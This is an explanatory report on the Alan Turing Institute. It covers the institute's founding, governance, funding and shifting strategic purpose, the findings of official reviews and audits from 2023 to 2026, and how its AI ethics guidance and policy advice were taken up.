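# The Alan Turing Institute's track record and influence: how it has been assessed

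## What the institute was set up to do and how its purpose changed

The Alan Turing Institute is a research body that the British government has designated as the national centre for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in 2015, has its headquarters in the British Library in London, and is named after the mathematician and wartime codebreaker Alan Turing. It does its own research, funds research at universities, trains data scientists and advises public bodies on AI. It had about 430 employees in the year to March 2025, and most of its income comes from the state.

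Critics and supporters have argued publicly for several years about whether the state gets enough in return for funding the institute, and some critics have called for its closure. The latest assessment credited it with "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The argument is hard to settle partly because the institute's official purpose has changed several times in eleven years, so work begun under one purpose was often judged under the next.

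### Founding and legal form

The idea came from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. In a June 2013 letter on "the age of algorithms", the council recommended that the government, universities and industry create a national centre to research algorithms and put data science to practical use. George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the institute in the 2014 budget, with £42 million for its first five years.

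The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), now part of the main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), was responsible for setting up the institute. Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London became its founding universities after international peer review, and each contributed £5 million. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, added £10 million over five years for work on engineering. Eight more universities joined in 2018: Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London and Southampton. They did not get the founders' legal standing, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) still lists only EPSRC and the five founding universities as members.

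The institute is a charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. A joint venture agreement binds the members. Trustees, not ministers, set the strategy and appoint the chief executive. Each founder may have one trustee on the board, and since the constitution was rewritten in February 2024, the board has had the final say on who that is. There must be at least as many independent trustees as founders' trustees, and the independent chair has a casting vote.

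So the institute is formally independent but depends on public money. EPSRC's position is especially awkward because it is a member of the company, the institute's largest single funder and the body that commissions a review of the institute's work every five years.

The charity's legal object is to further education for the public benefit, through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement, "in the fields of data sciences". It does not mention AI, health, the environment or defence. Every change of purpose since 2015 has therefore come through strategies, grant conditions and ministerial letters, while the legal object has stayed almost as broad as it could be.

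### From data science to defence

In 2015 the institute's remit was data science alone. Two years later a review for the government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti recommended that it take on AI as well, and it did. *Turing 2.0*, the strategy the institute published in March 2023, describes its earlier programmes as "a mixture of shapes and sizes", loosely aligned to a set of general challenges. They included work on engineering, Arctic sea ice forecasting and dementia diagnosis and, from 2017, work with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies.

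Turing 2.0 was an attempt to narrow this. Its authors argued that Britain had pockets of excellent research which were individually too small to make much difference to a national problem, and which rarely had a route from a new idea to its use. The institute would supply that route for a few large problems, or "grand challenges". Under each challenge would sit "missions", meaning narrower targets that a portfolio of projects could reach. To choose the challenges, the institute applied three tests:

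- Is there a significant social or economic problem or opportunity?
- Could data science and AI transform the field?
- Can the UK build a lasting competitive advantage in it, from unusual assets, historical strengths or distinctive capabilities?

Three areas passed the tests: health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. On the third test, the case for health rested on British medical research and the country's large sets of patient data, while the case for defence rested on the need for a capability under national control.

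Many other fields, including finance and education, could plausibly have met all three of these tests, and the tests do not explain why there should be three challenges. The strategy narrowed the institute's research but not its wider role. Alongside the grand challenges, the institute kept two other goals, training people in data science and informing public debate. It also promised to give government impartial advice, lead the national research community and act as a "front door" for foreign partners. The strategy's introduction describes large language models, the AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that underlie products such as ChatGPT, as "increasingly pervasive", but none of the three grand challenges was about them.

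EPSRC backed the plan when it responded to its *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), a five-year review that an independent panel carried out in 2023. The institute then reorganised itself around the three challenges, ending or spinning out dozens of projects that did not fit. Jean Innes, its chief executive at the time, wrote in the annual report that these decisions were no reflection on the quality of the work. A project could therefore be good by the institute's 2020 standard and still not be needed under the one it used in 2024.

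Little more than a year into the new arrangement, the government asked for another change. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary and head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), wrote to the institute asking it to focus on defence, national security and sovereign capability, meaning the country's ability to build and run important technology without relying on foreign suppliers. He also wanted new leadership, and warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding in 2026. Lord Vallance, a minister, summarised the request in a written answer that September, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) page. He acknowledged progress from recent reforms but said the institute still had to move from a broad portfolio of projects to a more focused model.

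The institute replied on 15 August 2025. *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that Innes and the chair, Douglas Gurr, agreed to "step up" the work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and to strengthen ties with those communities at executive and board level. Work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions "and the interests of our philanthropic and private funders". One of those funders, the drug company Roche, paid the institute £1 million in 2024-25 for research into why patients respond differently to treatments. Innes and Gurr also defended the institute's purpose, which they saw as doing science that industry or individual universities could not or would not do.

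In October the institute appeared to compromise. It commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, to advise its board on how to support the government's aims in defence, security and intelligence. But Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) describes a programme that still included health, cuts in carbon emissions, and forecasts of weather, oceans and sea ice. The institute had done such forecasting for years, but now put it under the heading of "sovereign capability", Kyle's term.

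In April 2026, UKRI announced the findings of a midterm review that the 2024 funding settlement had provided for. The recommendations in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* included a single-purpose mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". UKRI wanted a plan and a set of success factors by September 2026, for independent assessment. In March 2024, EPSRC, which is part of UKRI, had instead expected the same grant to support focused programmes within three grand challenges.

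The institute already worked on defence. Its trading subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, receives the income from its partnership with the defence and security services. In 2024-25 the subsidiary brought in £14.4 million, which was 29% of the group's total income and more than any other source except the research councils. Kyle and UKRI were asking the institute to put this partnership, its largest, at the centre of its work and to justify everything else by reference to it. This was a smaller change for the institute's finances than for staff who had joined to do research on the heart or sea ice.

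By the autumn of 2026 the move was visible but incomplete. An advertisement of 23 October, in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, lists the institute's strategic mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. Health is not listed, though a job advertisement is weak evidence that the health work has ended. The post was for a distinguished scientist in "sovereign language modelling", a subject that had no special place in Turing 2.0.

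The leadership changed along with the purpose. Andrew Blake was the first director, Alan Wilson followed as chief executive, and Adrian Smith led the institute from 2018 to 2023. Innes succeeded Smith and resigned in August 2025. Mark Girolami then served as interim head until May 2026, when George Williamson, who had run the government centre that develops technology for the security services, took over. Howard Covington chaired the board until 2022, followed by Gurr until April 2026, when Vanessa Lawrence became interim chair. According to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026), Williamson has since argued publicly that Britain needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off.

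### The money

The institute's core funding is a public grant that pays for executive, personnel, legal and computing staff, rent and some research support. The original £42 million came to £8.4 million a year. By the time of the quinquennial review, the annual figure was about £15 million, which the panel took as the minimum for the future. The 2023-24 accounts show that EPSRC provided that sum through a £10 million institute grant and a separate £5 million award for environment and sustainability.

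In the March 2024 budget the government promised the institute £100 million over five years, and EPSRC awarded it that May as the new core grant. Payments started at £18 million in 2024-25 and rise by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028-29. The average of £20 million a year is a third more than the institute had been getting, not adjusted for inflation.

Core funding is well under half of total income. The regulator of charities in England and Wales publishes the totals in the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, from which these figures come:

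| Year to 31 March | Total income (£m) | Total spending (£m) | Government grants (£m) | Government contracts (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 51.1 | 39.3 | 35.0 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 52.5 | 47.3 | 32.1 | 5.6 |
| 2024 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 21.9 | 9.0 |
| 2025 | 49.0 | 58.1 | 24.2 | 12.9 |

The institute took in about £22 million more than it spent in the first three of these years, then spent £17 million more than it took in over the next two. It says the latest deficit arose because it was using up money received earlier and starting new projects while still reviewing the old ones. It employed an average of 433 people in 2024-25, almost the same as the year before, and their pay and related costs came to £31.5 million. About a quarter of all spending went on grants to universities and other bodies.

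Government contracts more than quadrupled over the period, which affects any claim about leverage, meaning the money from other sources that core funding helps to attract. In 2024-25 the institute had about £1.75 of other income for every pound of core grant. However, government grants and contracts made up about three quarters of its whole income that year. The remaining income, roughly £12 million, came from companies, foundations, foreign partners and interest on savings. Whether a Ministry of Defence contract counts as leverage or as a second public subsidy depends on whether the department would have bought the same work elsewhere.

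### Five questions in one

Given the institute's history, asking only whether it succeeded is too coarse. The quinquennial review panel used its own criteria, including the quality of the programme and the value it added. It also said a national institute should bring together the best experts, stay impartial, represent the country abroad and have a defined role towards government. The evidence can be weighed against five questions that cover most of what people disagree about.

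Research quality is the most familiar. Other scientists can judge a paper without knowing who paid for it or why.

Additionality, which means doing work that universities or other bodies could not or would not do on their own, is harder to judge because it requires a guess about what would have happened without the institute. One example is Aardvark, a system that replaces the whole chain of steps in weather forecasting with a single AI model. Researchers at Cambridge developed it with the institute's support and described it in *Nature*. One can accept that it is first-rate and still wonder whether Cambridge would have built it anyway. The panel heard both opinions about the institute's research programmes in general.

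A strong research record can make it harder for the institute to convene, or bring the country's researchers together. An institute that hires good people and wins grants competes with the universities it is supposed to unite, and some of the people the panel interviewed saw it as a rival. Distributing the money widely would please more universities, but might leave the institute with little research of its own.

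Advice to government calls for different strengths, such as timeliness and an understanding of what officials have to decide. A short practical guide may reach thousands of civil servants who would never see a theorem, however good. If ministers direct the institute's programme more closely, they are more likely to use its work, but the institute will find it harder to offer the impartial voice it promised in Turing 2.0.

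Value for money depends on all of these and on whether the benefits justify the public money spent, compared with other uses such as ordinary research grants to universities. Excellent work that would have happened anyway is poor value, and so is useful work with too large an overhead. The answer also depends on whose benefits count. A cheap and original piece of heart research is good value to a health department but may be worth very little to a funder that wants a defence institute. The reviewers in UKRI's midterm review found clear scientific excellence and unsatisfactory value for money, and these findings are compatible. Eleven years after the institute opened, they also recommended that it agree with EPSRC on a framework for measuring value for money.

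## What official reviews and audits concluded

The 2023 quinquennial review is still the fullest official assessment of the institute, and it appears to be the only one with a full public report. Most of the public evidence on how officials judged the institute therefore comes from a single panel, which finished its work before EPSRC awarded the £100 million grant and before ministers asked the institute to concentrate on defence.

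### How the 2023 panel worked

Nick Jennings, an AI researcher and the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the review for EPSRC. The six other members were two people from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, two from universities, one from the quantum technology sector, and the chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport. They judged the institute on the quality of its programme, its vision and strategy, its leadership and management, and the value it added. They looked back over five years, but their main job was to help EPSRC decide how much funding to give the institute in future, and for what.

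The panel's independence had some limits. Kedar Pandya of EPSRC advised the panel, was to receive its recommendations, and wrote EPSRC's reply to them. EPSRC staff served as the panel's secretariat, and the defence laboratory is one of the institute's partners. The panel still criticised EPSRC on several points.

A bigger limit is that the panel heard mostly from people connected with the institute. Of the 61 interviewees it listed, 35 worked for the institute or advised it: 26 staff (including the outgoing and incoming chief executives), four trustees, two fellows and three members of advisory groups. The other 26 included partners such as Roche and the intelligence agency GCHQ, officials from government and the research councils, and AI researchers from Norway, Spain and the United States. Only seven of the 26 were listed under a British university, two of them at University College London,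 a founder of the institute. That is a small sample for judging additionality, since British universities are the bodies most likely to have done the institute's work without it. The panel's rules also required four members to be present when it met people connected with the institute, but only two when it met outsiders.

The panel relied heavily on documents from the institute for the rest of its evidence. The institute had run several hundred projects in five years, and it presented five activities to the panel as its "Jewels in the Crown", including its ethics guidance and its partnership with the defence and security services. The panel noted other projects, but it published no comparison of citations and no peer review of a sample of papers. Its praise for the research is the opinion of well-qualified people, based partly on work the institute had selected.

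### "Clear value" and five concerns

The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research with an impact outside the institute, and saw "clear value" in what the institute had done. It described the institute's brand as internationally recognised. Several foreign and industrial partners told the panel that the institute was a "one-stop shop" through which they could reach academics at many British universities. Interviewees in Britain were less confident than those abroad that the institute could represent the country.

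But the panel also raised concerns about governance, the implementation of the strategy, relationships with the rest of the AI community, financial management and operational effectiveness.

Jean Innes, replying for the institute, wrote that the condition on governance was the most crucial. Under the original joint venture agreement, the trustees took part in operational decisions and any board member could veto a decision. The panel found that this had sometimes slowed decisions and made change difficult. It also saw a risk that the founding universities had too much say, and it reported that outsiders, especially academics, thought the institute was not inclusive. By 2023 the founders no longer contributed to core funding, and the panel found it "hard to justify" that they still held a veto over a state-funded body. When EPSRC published the report the following spring, Times Higher Education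 ran the headline *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

The panel supported the Turing 2.0 strategy but thought the institute's leaders had explained it better in interviews than in the published document. It doubted whether staff were as clear about the plan as the chief executive and chair. The institute had not told the panel which existing projects it would stop, which new ones it would start or what results it expected.

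The review criticised the institute's focus more mildly than others have suggested. According to Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*, a minister told the House of Lords in May 2025 that the reviewers had found the institute "spread thinly across a broad area". The panel welcomed the "tighter focus" of Turing 2.0, which implies that the earlier focus was too loose. But it also called the institute's wide and expanding remit an asset to the country, and asked only that UKRI and DSIT agree on how to pay for any large expansion.

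The complaint about relationships came mainly from academics. Several told the panel that the institute competed with universities for grants and contracts while presenting itself as their collaborator, and some outsiders said that it duplicated work already being done elsewhere. Others disagreed. The panel concluded that some parts of the institute, but not all, did work that universities could not easily do. It did not estimate how large those parts were or count the grants that the institute had won in competition with universities. It recommended that EPSRC and the institute agree on when the institute could bid for UKRI money.

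On operational effectiveness, the panel described confusion about the institute's role that was only partly the institute's fault. Nobody had defined what it should do for government or business, or how it should divide its effort between its own research and bringing other researchers together. The panel wanted the institute's leaders, EPSRC and the government to settle this between them.

The panel also held EPSRC responsible for some of the institute's difficulties. For the previous couple of years, EPSRC had awarded core funding one year at a time, which kept the institute from planning ahead or starting multi-year programmes without serious financial risk. The panel asked for a settlement of at least five years. It also recommended that UKRI and EPSRC not reuse the model, processes and governance of the original set-up, for this institute or any other, without understanding the implications.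 The panel thus traced some of the institute's early trouble to decisions its founders and funders made in 2015, before it had any staff.

The panel backed five more years of core funding on four conditions:

- a revised constitution under which the institute would act independently and in the interests of the whole country, by the end of 2024
- a clearer account of what Turing 2.0 involved and what it should achieve, by March 2024
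- a plan for carrying out the strategy, with milestones, performance indicators and a list of activities to stop or change, by March 2024
- a financial plan for five years, covering all income and spending, by March 2024.

The report is inconsistent about how strict these conditions were. According to the main text, a clear timeline for meeting a condition was enough for EPSRC to release more money, but the table of conditions also required a resolution. Innes wrote in the published reply that the rewritten constitution already satisfied EPSRC and the panel. There is less evidence that the other three conditions were met. Pandya wrote in March 2024 that a plan of action was in place and that some changes were complete and others "in train". EPSRC made the award two months later.

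### The two audits

While the panel was at work, UKRI's own auditors carried out two audits, one of governance and one of funding. EPSRC published summaries of both with the review.

The governance auditors gave an opinion of "moderate assurance", meaning that the institute needed some improvements to its governance, risk management and controls. This is the second-highest of the four grades that British government auditors usually use (substantial, moderate, limited and unsatisfactory). The auditors wrote that the institute had a good governance system and a robust approach to risk, but that it had chosen not to appoint an internal auditor and needed a better way of getting strategic advice from outside. They also thought that more structured reporting requirements from EPSRC would ease "some tensions" between the funder and the institute.

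The auditors approved of a system that the panel wanted to change fundamentally because the two were assessing different things. The auditors mostly checked whether the board and its committees managed risk and kept control of the organisation, while the panel asked whose interests the board served. A board can manage risk well and still give five universities too much power. The auditors agreed with the panel about the constitution, and also wanted the institute to renegotiate it with its founders.

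The funding auditors gave the lower opinion of "limited assurance", mainly because of timesheets. When a research grant pays for part of someone's time, the institute charges the grant for the hours worked, so staff have to record how they divide their time between projects. They did not do this consistently across UKRI projects, and the institute could not show that the staff costs it had charged matched the hours worked. The auditors placed no significant reliance on the figures for anyone who did not spend all of their time on a single UKRI project.

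The auditors had two other concerns. The institute charged projects a flat rate for overheads and buildings because it had no method for calculating the true cost. It also recorded core spending when it paid the money and not when it incurred the cost, which makes it harder to match spending to the year's work. EPSRC had agreed to the flat rate as an interim solution, and the cash accounting followed EPSRC's earlier guidance. Because of the audit, UKRI decided to examine the institute's final spending claims more closely before paying them, until the institute had fixed the problems.

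In the published summary, the auditors reported that the institute's records were too poor to rule out errors in what it had charged, but they did not allege fraud or misspending. The institute's 2022-23 annual accounts had received an unqualified opinion, the normal clean result. That is compatible with "limited assurance", because annual accounts give a fair picture of total income and spending but need not show which research a particular pound of public money paid for.

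### Whether the panel measured value for money

In the terms of reference, EPSRC had asked the panel to consider whether the value the institute added justified this form of support or whether another funding arrangement would be better. EPSRC also asked it to look at the value for money of the central executive and administration, and at institutes of similar size and remit. One of the four criteria mentioned economic value.

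The panel's report does not estimate economic value, compare the institute's costs with another institute's, or calculate a ratio of benefits to costs. This is mainly because the panel could not work out from the institute's documents how it had used its core funding, and so could not tell where that money had produced benefits. The funding auditors had the same difficulty. The panel thought that core funding should go mainly to leading research and to bringing researchers together, but could not check whether it had. The institute also gave the panel no financial projections for the next five years.

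Better bookkeeping would have solved only part of the problem. Calculating even a rough ratio would require dividing the core grant among the institute's activities, valuing the results of each, and subtracting what universities would have achieved anyway. Valuing the results requires agreed measures of impact, and the governance auditors said the institute had yet to develop standard ones. The panel's witnesses flatly disagreed about what universities would have achieved without the institute.

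The panel's one argument about value for money favoured a larger grant. It warned that if core funding fell too low, the institute would be unable to attract much other money or act on its priorities, and the public would get poor value from what it did spend. This is plausible for an organisation with a London headquarters and large fixed costs. But the panel did not calculate how low was too low. Its minimum of £15 million a year was the amount EPSRC had paid for the past two years. The panel also repeatedly mentioned leverage, which measures how much money comes in but doesn't show how much good the institute does with it.

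The panel members who found "clear value" were informed and had seen good work, but they could not see what it had cost. Their judgment is therefore not evidence that the institute repaid its grant, and the missing figures do not show that the money was wasted. The lack of figures does count against the institute's management and, to some extent, against EPSRC, which had been paying the grant for eight years.

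### A short review and two complaints

UKRI paid for another review in early 2025. The contract notice, *Provision of Reviews for the Alan Turing Institute gateway 3 Review* (2025), lists a value of £15,292.75 before tax and a term of eleven days from 25 February. Gateway reviews are brief examinations of public projects at set stages, and the third normally comes before a decision to commit the main investment. But EPSRC had awarded the core grant nine months earlier, and it is not clear which decision the review was meant to inform. Its findings do not appear to be public.

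Staff complaints prompted two further inquiries, neither of which assessed the institute's research. In December 2024, staff complained anonymously to UKRI. Lord Vallance said in a written answer in September 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that UKRI had not investigated because the institute is independent and handles complaints about itself. UKRI instead passed the complaint to the institute's whistleblowing team and later received the response to an independent review of it. The institute has said that the investigation found no concerns, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. The review does not seem to be public, so outsiders must rely on the institute's account of what the investigators examined.

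Staff then took concerns about governance and internal culture to the Charity Commission. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that the commission had opened a regulatory compliance case by early September 2025. In March 2026 the commission gave the institute regulatory advice, one of its milder tools. Such advice explains to trustees what they should do to meet their legal duties, and is not a finding of misconduct. For the most serious concerns, the commission can open a statutory inquiry, which gives it stronger powers over a charity and its trustees. Because the commission's job is to see that trustees run a charity properly and in line with its purposes, its advice has some bearing on the institute's governance but almost none on whether the research was good or worth the money.

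### The midterm review of April 2026

UKRI announced the results of its midterm review over the Easter weekend of 2026. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* noted that Gurr had left as chair only the week before and that Williamson had not yet started as chief executive. Most of the people who had to act on the review had not run the institute during the period it covered.

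The reviewers recognised the institute's scientific excellence, strong foundations, and good people and partnerships, but called both its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI called the review independent and referred to a panel, but in its announcement it did not name the members, describe their evidence or explain how they judged value for money. A full report does not appear to be public.

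This makes the harsher half of the verdict hard to interpret. The reviewers may have found high overheads or disappointing results, or they may have found good work on subjects the government no longer wanted to fund. In 2023 the Jennings panel endorsed the three grand challenges that the midterm reviewers later wanted to replace with a single mission.

The four other recommendations are less affected by the change of purpose, and some of them were familiar:

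| What the midterm reviewers recommended in 2026 | The position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Stronger and more transparent prioritisation and governance | The panel made a new constitution, and a list of activities to stop, conditions of funding |
| Reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny | The panel interviewed a member of the institute's Science and Innovation Advisory Group; auditors wanted more strategic advice from outside |
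| Better engagement with key stakeholders, including seats on the board | The panel wanted a board that represented more of the AI community |
| A value for money framework agreed with EPSRC | The panel could not trace core funding and asked for a financial plan and performance indicators |

The word "reinstating" suggests that the institute let outside scientific scrutiny lapse after 2023. If so, it had gone backwards on something that both sets of reviewers considered important. The last recommendation suggests that the institute and EPSRC still had no agreed way of measuring value for money, more than two years after the panel pointed out the gap. The midterm reviewers would then have reached their unfavourable verdict without one. That verdict deserves even more caution than the favourable one of 2023, because the earlier panel published its reasoning and the names of the people it had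 interviewed.

UKRI promised to help Williamson write the plan due in September, ahead of the independent assessment. Charlotte Deane, its official responsible for AI, said UKRI was "prepared to make difficult changes" where the national interest required them.

### The assessment reported in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education reported that the institute was making "positive progress" towards better value for money for the taxpayer, and that reviewers thought it was heading in the right direction after a turbulent period. This is the most favourable official news about the institute's finances since its dispute with ministers began.

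Their review may be the independent assessment that UKRI promised in April. The timing fits, since reviewers would have had about two months to examine a plan finished in September. But Times Higher Education called its source a "midterm review", which was UKRI's name for the April exercise, and also an "academic review", which does not sound like a check on a management plan. It is unlikely to be the April review itself, because those reviewers found value for money unsatisfactory. The document does not appear to be public, so the link to UKRI's promise is a guess and the quality of the evidence is hard to judge.

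The institute could also have made a good deal of "progress" since April and still not be satisfactory. Williamson had been in post for about six months, which was long enough to cut costs, set priorities and tidy up the accounts, but hardly long enough for new research to produce measurable benefits. The weight of the reviewers' verdict depends largely on whether they had the value for money framework that their predecessors recommended in April. If they did, this may be the first official verdict on the institute's value for money based on a measure that the institute and its main funder had agreed beforehand.

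## Where its ethics guidance, policy advice and research were used

The official reviewers could not tell what the core grant had paid for. Documents from other organisations give a better idea of how the institute's work was used, especially its ethics guidance and its advice to government. They can show four levels of influence. At the lowest level, the institute has published something. At the second, another body cites or endorses it, and at the third, another body adopts it as its own policy or guidance. At the highest, somebody makes a different decision because of it. Evidence of this is rare for any research body, partly because officials seldom write down why they did not build or buy a system.

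Four pieces of ethics and standards work have the strongest claims:

| Work | The institute's partners | Legal force | Highest level in public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to AI ethics and safety in the public sector (2019) | Office for AI, Government Digital Service | None | Adopted by the UK government |
| Guidance on explaining AI decisions (2020) | Information Commissioner's Office | Good practice, not a statutory code | Adopted by the regulator |
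| AI Standards Hub (2022) | British Standards Institution, National Physical Laboratory | None | Endorsed by the 2023 review panel |
| Human rights impact assessment for AI (2024) | Council of Europe | None | Adopted by the Council of Europe |

### The 2019 guide for the public sector

The institute set up a public policy programme in May 2018 to help governments use data and AI. A year later David Leslie, an ethicist in the programme, wrote *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* for public bodies that wanted to build or use AI systems. It formed part of a wider government guide. Two government units, the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service, led work on the guide, and the institute contributed the material on ethics and safety, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019). One chapter of the UK government's *A guide to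 using artificial intelligence in the public sector* summarises Leslie's text and directs readers to the full version.

Leslie asks project teams to start from four values (respect, connect, care and protect) and to decide whether the project is ethically permissible. Teams that go ahead then design the system around fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Each principle comes with requirements. For accountability, for example, people must be answerable for the system at every stage of its design and use, and the team must monitor the system's activity so that others can review it. For transparency, the team must be able to tell an affected person in everyday language why the system produced a particular result. The law does not require public bodies to follow the guide.

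The most detailed outside assessment of the guidance is *AI and Public Standards*, published in February 2020 by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards. The committee's contributors included Helen Margetts, who directed the institute's policy programme. The committee called the guidance "comprehensive and valuable" and thought the four design principles were clear and suited to public bodies. But the full document was nearly 100 pages long and, although it was written for leaders, assumed more technical knowledge than the head of a school, council or police force could reasonably be expected to have. Most public bodies would have needed a specialist to apply it. The committee thought it would work better as a source for shorter guides to particular sectors.

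The committee also objected that the government had endorsed three sets of ethical principles: Leslie's, a government department's Data Ethics Framework, and those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It wrote that this "confuses the landscape" and that public bodies "may be uncertain" which principles to follow. This wording describes a risk of confusion rather than actual cases of it. The criticism was aimed more at the government than at the institute, which had written one of the three sets.

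In DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), ministers agreed that the number and variety of principles might cause confusion, and pointed officials to a new online list of guidance. They described the Data Ethics Framework as "widely adopted" by departments, but did not say this of the guide that included Leslie's chapter. They did say that the government's guidelines for buying AI drew on his principles, which is good evidence that his work shaped other official guidance.

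The 2021 National AI Strategy recommended turning the guide into practical workbooks, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024). The institute wrote eight, with exercises for staff workshops and case studies from particular sectors. The workbooks list the Office for AI and EPSRC as funders. They were a sensible answer to the committee's complaint, but the first four did not come out until December 2023, almost four years after the committee's report.

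Say (2023) reported in *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI* that, according to Leslie, the 2019 guidance was by then widely used. Evidence from the users themselves is patchier, but one department clearly adopted the guidance. The Department for Business and Trade had the institute write a version for the department, *Process Based Governance in Action* (Alan Turing Institute, 2024), and the department's digital director contributed a foreword.

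In July 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life asked 31 public bodies how they governed AI, and 13 replied. Its 2024 follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, summarises their answers. Only the Ministry of Justice is recorded as mentioning the institute, with which it was writing an ethical framework for AI and data science in criminal justice. The others mostly described their own arrangements, such as the tax authority's handbook on predictive analytics. They might have mentioned the institute's guidance if they used it regularly, but this is weak evidence that they did not, because the committee had not asked which guidance they followed.

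The committee also wrote to 49 regulators, and 25 replied. Most knew of guidance from the institute and several other bodies, but almost all got most of their advice from one another. Some, including the Food Standards Agency, found the guidance "crowded, inconsistent and providing limited practical guidance". The overlap the committee had criticised in 2020 evidently remained.

There is no good count of the departments that use the guide. The nearest figure is in *Rethink government with AI* (Dorobantu, 2022), a set of slides from a 2020 winter school. Cosmina Dorobantu of the policy programme counted 13 government departments among 70 public bodies that had "reached out to the programme for help". These requests are a sign of a good reputation, but they do not show that the departments adopted the institute's guidance. In its *Annual Report 2023–24*, the institute says it produced the world's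 "first and most-cited" public sector guidance on AI ethics and explainability, but it gives no citation figures. The 2023 review panel called the guidance the first of its kind to win international recognition, though the institute had presented it to the panel as one of its best achievements.

The guide probably matters less to officials now than it did in 2020. The many contributors to the UK government's AI playbook of February 2025 included the institute, other academic bodies, and companies such as Google and Microsoft. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* presents the Data and AI Ethics Framework, published in late 2025, as the framework for the whole of government.

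### Explaining decisions made with AI

The institute's other well-known guidance has the backing of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that enforces data protection law and can penalise organisations that break it. The ICO and the institute published the guidance in May 2020, and the government had promised it in a deal with the AI industry (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*).

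The guidance is for any organisation that uses AI to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. The organisation should be able to explain both the process and the result to the person affected. One part, for data protection and compliance staff, defines the types of explanation. Another, the ICO's *Explaining AI in practice*, covers the technical work, including extra tools for working out how a "black box" system reached its result. It also covers how to present the explanation to the person who needs it.

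The ICO's *The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. A company can ignore the guidance without breaking the law, as long as it meets its data protection duties in some other way. But a company that expects the ICO to inspect it has a reason to read the guidance, which gives it more influence than a university could have given it.

The guidance is also easy to find, since the government and the National Health Service both list it. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, referred readers to it for more on explaining AI decisions, but called it the ICO's guidance and did not mention the institute. These citations and endorsements do not show that a bank or a hospital changed how it explained a decision.

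The guidance may not last in its present form. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* states that the ICO put the guidance under review after a new data law took effect in June 2025. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported that the ICO was still preparing the code in August. Some of the institute's work will gain legal standing if the ICO reuses the 2020 guidance in the code, but the code may displace the guidance if the ICO starts afresh.

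### Standards and human rights

The AI Standards Hub is a service that helps people find, understand and take part in writing technical standards, which are agreed specifications for how to build, test or manage something. Users of the hub take on no obligations, and the standards themselves are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

In the hub's first year, to October 2023, the institute counted 1,500 registered members, a database of more than 350 AI standards, seven online training modules and a forum for over 30 regulatory bodies. The forum has the most potential influence, because some regulators can set requirements for whole industries. But these figures measure activity rather than results, and membership of the forum does not show that any regulator has used a standard because of it.

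In December 2024 the institute announced that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, had adopted HUDERIA, a human rights assessment framework developed by the institute's researchers. Users of the framework analyse the setting in which an AI system will operate, consult people it may affect, assess the likely harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and plan how to reduce that harm. HUDERIA accompanies the council's treaty on AI but is not legally binding, so governments can use other methods.

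Adoption by an international body is high recognition for applied ethics work, but the adoption is recent and does not show how many governments or companies have carried out an assessment. The institute's ethics researchers have also worked with other international bodies, including UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. They helped design its online observatory of AI ethics and governance, which launched in February 2024.

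### Advice to government

The evidence on direct advice is more mixed. EPSRC's quinquennial review panel found that some departments trusted the institute's advice, and praised its contributions to civil service training and its practice of placing staff in departments. Officials elsewhere in government told the panel that the institute could not always respond in the way they needed, or fast enough. Placing staff in departments had not solved this. The panel thought the institute would need a different staffing model and much more money if ministers wanted it to be a main source of advice. It was also concerned that nobody at the institute had overall responsibility for checking the quality of advice issued under its name.

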